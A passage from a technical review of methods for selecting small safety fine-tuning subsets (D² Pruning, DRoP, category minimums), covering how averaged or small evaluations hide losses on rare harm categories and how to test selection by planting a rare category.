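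With a tenth of CIFAR-10, this method reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for random selection. But rare cases often look difficult, so discarding the hardest examples risks losing them. Zheng and colleagues tried several cut-offs and used the best one. For subsets of a tenth, they first discarded the hardest 30% of CIFAR-10 and the hardest half of CIFAR-100. They measured only average accuracy, which doesn't show whether this removed a rare group. A developer could check the hardest examples by hand before discarding any.

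Dharmasiri and colleagues tested how stratified selection affects worst-group accuracy, apparently without a cut-off. When they used EL2N scores and kept 40% of the data, stratified selection beat random selection on four of ten datasets, lost on four and tied on two. Each score interval can contain many kinds of case, so a random draw from it can still miss a rare one.

Kumar and colleagues ran the closest test on safety data. They built smaller training sets by taking the same fraction of examples from each difficulty level, without adding extra rare examples.

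### Balancing difficulty and diversity

Maharana, Yadav and Bansal (2023), in *D² Pruning*, link each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Example $i$ starts with a difficulty score $x_i$. The weight of a link is $e_{ij} = \exp(-\gamma d_{ij}^2)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two examples, so it is close to 1 for near-duplicates and close to 0 for distant neighbours. The method first adds the neighbours' weighted scores to each example's own:

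$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_j e_{ij}\,x_j .$$

It then selects the example $k$ with the highest score and lowers the scores of its neighbours:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - e_{kj}\,x_k .$$

The second step repeats until the budget runs out, and it can use a different value of $\gamma$.

For example, suppose three similar requests for a fake bank e-mail each have a difficulty of 0.6 and links of weight 0.8 to one another. A request about poisoning has a difficulty of 0.5 and no close neighbours. The first step raises each bank request's score to $0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 1.56$. After the method selects one of them, the other two fall to about 0.31, so it selects the poisoning request next. Ranking by difficulty alone would have selected a second bank request instead.

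The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet and two text datasets, IMDb and ANLI. The IMDb task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The ANLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its examples were written by people trying to fool earlier models.

| Dataset and share kept | Random | Stratified | D² Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 20% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
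| ImageNet, 10% | 52.3% | 57.3% | 55.6% |
| IMDb, 20% | 84.6% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| IMDb, 10% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| ANLI, 20% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 44.5% |
| ANLI, 10% | 40.3% | 40.4% | 40.3% |

With a tenth of the data, both methods helped a great deal on IMDb, where accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, under four ways of ranking examples by difficulty. Neither method helped on ANLI at that size. The comparison with random selection also somewhat favours D² Pruning, because Maharana and colleagues reported the best of three settings on ImageNet, while random selection has no settings to tune.

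These averages do not show whether the subset kept rare cases. The first step could make rare cases less likely to be selected, because an isolated example gets no boost from neighbours. If the dataset had 30 separate groups like the bank requests, the method would select one example from each before it reached the poisoning request.

D² Pruning appears to be untested on refusals, but two related methods, DOG-DPO and the SPARD method of Chen and colleagues, have worked on safety data.

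### Larger quotas for weaker categories

DRoP, the method of Vysogorets and colleagues, keeps more examples from the classes that a model finds harder. It trains a preliminary model on all the data and measures its accuracy $r_k$ on held-out examples of each class $k$. If $d$ is the fraction of the whole dataset to keep, the fraction to keep from class $k$ is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(1-r_k),$$

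where $N_k$ of the $N$ examples belong to class $k$. If a fraction comes out above 1, the method keeps the whole class and gives the spare places to the others. Within each class, it chooses at random.

The next table applies the formula to three invented categories of harm, with the unsafe rate as the error and a budget of 280.

| Category | Examples | Unsafe rate | Kept by DRoP | Expected in a random subset |
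|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 600 | 10% | 120 | 179 |
| Hacking | 300 | 20% | 120 | 89 |
| Poisoning | 40 | 50% | 40 | 12 |

Training on half of CIFAR-100, selected with DRoP, raised accuracy on the worst class to 45.4%, compared with 35.8% for the full dataset. Average accuracy fell by a little under six points. Training on the full dataset with more weight on difficult classes raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

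A simple theoretical model shows why evening out error rates between classes can lower average accuracy. Two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions, one twice as spread out as the other. The dividing line with the best average accuracy gives error rates of 4.8% and 12.1%. Keeping half as many examples of the easier class moves the line until both error rates are 9.1%, which raises the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

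Vysogorets and colleagues also tested image datasets in which the largest class was up to 20 times the size of the smallest. DRoP still beat hard selection, but a rare harm can be hundreds of times scarcer than a common one. Nobody seems to have tested DRoP on safety data. One problem would be measuring each category's error. If the preliminary model happened to refuse all ten held-out requests about poisoning, the formula would keep no poisoning examples.

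### A minimum for every category

Guaranteeing each category a minimum number of examples keeps rare categories in the subset. In a subset of 700 examples covering 20 categories, a minimum of 20 per category takes 400 places and leaves 300 to fill by ranking. If a category has only 20 examples in a pool of 40,000, the subset includes all of them, whereas a random sample of 700 would probably include none.

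Setting a minimum for each category displaces some highly ranked examples. The number displaced can be much lower than 400, because examples that would have been selected anyway count towards the minimum. Suppose the top 700 already include at least 20 examples from 15 categories and four from each of the other five. Filling the gaps then displaces only 80 examples. But if the ranking favours wrong labels, it is safer to fill the minimums at random, even though this takes all 400 places away from the ranking. A minimum of 35 per category would use the entire budget.

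Safety researchers have tried category balancing more than the other remedies. Pham and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples from each category, which gave small gains over plain random selection. In *STAR-1*, Wang and colleagues balanced categories after grading the responses, but they did not train on an unbalanced version, so the effect of balancing is unknown. *DT-Guard* (2026) also sampled by category to protect sparse categories when it cut a safety classifier's training data to 811,897 examples, 42% of the original. Sparse categories are far easier to preserve in a subset of that size than in one that keeps only 2% of the data.

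Balancing can also do harm. Dharmasiri and colleagues' group-balanced policy raised worst-group accuracy compared with random selection on seven of their ten datasets, but lowered it on three, including both text datasets.

Some of the places reserved in a safety subset should go to harmless questions with helpful answers, since filling them all with refusals could cause over-refusal.

### Unknown categories and noisy examples

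If the requests have no category labels, a developer can cluster them and set a minimum number of examples for each cluster. The clusters may reflect style more than harm, so someone should read a few examples from each. An "other" category with its own minimum also helps. Wang and colleagues left out requests that GPT-4o could not place in any of their eight categories. Many of these were harmless or disputed, but excluding such requests could also discard examples of a new kind of harm.

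A category with only six examples cannot fill 20 places in the subset, and some of the six may be wrong. A person can read all six to check them. If a response is bad, it is better to correct it than to drop the example, because the request may still be useful. Repeating the six to fill the remaining places would give them more weight but add no new requests.

The other option is to write more examples. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) generates examples for safety-related features that are missing from the data. A small number of these examples covered nearly all the target features, while ordinary sampling and unguided generation left substantial gaps. Generated examples still need checking. An experienced reviewer read 200 of the borderline requests that Li and colleagues generated and found 91% suitable. A developer should also set aside some of the original requests for testing before generating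 new ones from the rest. Otherwise, the test may only measure how well the model learned the generator's style.

### How averages and small tests hide losses

The effect of one category on the average is its share of the test multiplied by its change. If a category makes up 1% of the test prompts and its unsafe rate rises from 2% to 60%, the average rises by

$$0.01 \times (60 - 2) = 0.58 \text{ percentage points}.$$

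In a test of 5,000 prompts, this category would have 50, and the number of unsafe responses would rise from about 1 to 30. Anyone who looked at the category separately would notice the rise, but the change in the average could easily be mistaken for chance, because repeated runs of the same training can differ far more. When Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen three times with standard DPO, its harmful response rates on AdvBench had a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

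*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reported results by category and found a possible loss that an average could hide. It fine-tuned WildGuard, a safety classifier, with a defence intended to preserve its safety. The attack success rate for physical harm was 0% before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning without the defence, but 10% after fine-tuning with it. The paper attributes this to a shortage of physical-harm prompts in the data that the defence used. If the 22 categories are equally large, the increase would add less than half a point to the average. But several of the reported changes are multiples of 10 points, which suggests that some categories had only about ten prompts, so the 10% could be a single failure.

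Small tests can also miss a problem completely. If the true unsafe rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Prompts without a failure | Highest compatible unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
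| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 10%, a test needs about 140 prompts in that category for each model.

Published results for individual categories often use far fewer prompts. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), the percentages imply between 12 and 21 prompts per category. That is enough to detect a very large change, such as the one after fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, when the success rate of GCG attacks rose from 0% to 50% for general crime but stayed at 8.3% for chemicals. After fine-tuning on legal data, the rate for copyright rose from 9.5% to 23.8%, but this is probably a change from two failures to five, which is too small to interpret.

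Rewording the same prompts is only a partial solution. One test in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, covers 14 harmful behaviours in its physical-harm category and 11 in its mental-harm category. The physical-harm rates go as low as 0.1%, so they must come from hundreds of attempts, but testing the same 14 behaviours repeatedly gives little evidence about any others.

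Testing many categories also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a developer tests 20 categories separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A category that looks worse therefore needs a second test with new prompts.

### A sound comparison

A fair test of a selection method needs several training sets, because each comparison answers a different question.

| Training set | Purpose |
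|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | find the requests that the model already refuses |
| Full dataset | measure what is lost by cutting the data |
| Five random subsets | measure the effects of size and luck |
| Five random subsets with category minimums | measure the effect of the minimums |
| Selected subset with the same minimums | measure the effect of the ranking |

All the subsets should be the same size, and each set needs at least three training runs. That makes 36 runs, 33 of them on small subsets. Li and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour for 2,400 examples, so this is practical for models the size of theirs.

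The models trained on the subset and on the full dataset also need comparable amounts of training, since the same number of passes gives the subset model fewer steps. Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the number of steps equal by making more passes over smaller subsets. But many passes over a few hundred refusals could cause over-refusal, so it is best to try both equal passes and equal steps.

The learning rate can change the results too. In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues found that raising it tenfold made the loss of safety much worse on most tasks. It also generally improved task accuracy, so developers may well choose the higher rate. A selection method should be tested at both rates.

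The results should include the rate of unsafe responses for each category of harm and the refusal rate for harmless questions on the same subjects. They should also cover attacks and languages that were not used to select the examples. For instance, if a method chose examples using plain English requests, the test could include role play and requests in Arabic.

Kumar and colleagues checked that their test prompts differed from the training prompts by training a classifier on the prompts' embeddings to tell the two sets apart. Given one prompt from each set, it ranked them correctly at least 96% of the time, compared with about 50% for two samples of the training data. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts, which made failures on rare harms easier to see.

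Automatic judges add their own errors. Kumar and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotations on 93% of 200 responses. If only 2% of responses are unsafe, a judge that is wrong 7% of the time can make more mistakes than there are real failures, so people should read the responses for a rare category.

Li and colleagues' comparison has many of these features, but it lacks repeated random draws and results by category of harm.

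### Planting a rare case

Even a careful comparison can miss a harm that nobody thought to test. A developer can measure this risk by adding a known rare category to the data and following it through selection:

1. Choose a narrow kind of harm that the starting model often helps with, and remove any existing examples of it from the pool.
2. Write 20 training examples and a separate set of about 300 test requests, some plain and some disguised.
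3. Mix the 20 examples into a pool of 40,000 without giving the selection method their category.
4. Run the selection at several budgets and record the rank of each planted example and whether it survives.
5. Train one model on the selected subset and another on the same subset with the 20 examples swapped in for common ones, then give both models the test requests.

One planted category is not enough to judge a method. A random subset of 700 would contain none of the 20 examples about 70% of the time, so a method that misses them might be no worse than random selection. With ten planted categories, random selection would miss all ten only about 3% of the time. Steps 1 to 4 need no safety fine-tuning beyond what the selection method itself requires, so repeating them takes fairly little compute. The developer could also plant one category in another language and one with a few wrong responses.

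The last step is a small version of the experiment proposed earlier for distinguishing a gap in the data from a loss of safety. If only the model trained with the planted examples refuses the test requests, selection caused the loss. If both models comply, including the one trained on all 20 examples, then 20 is too few or the examples are poor, and setting a minimum of 20 would give false reassurance.
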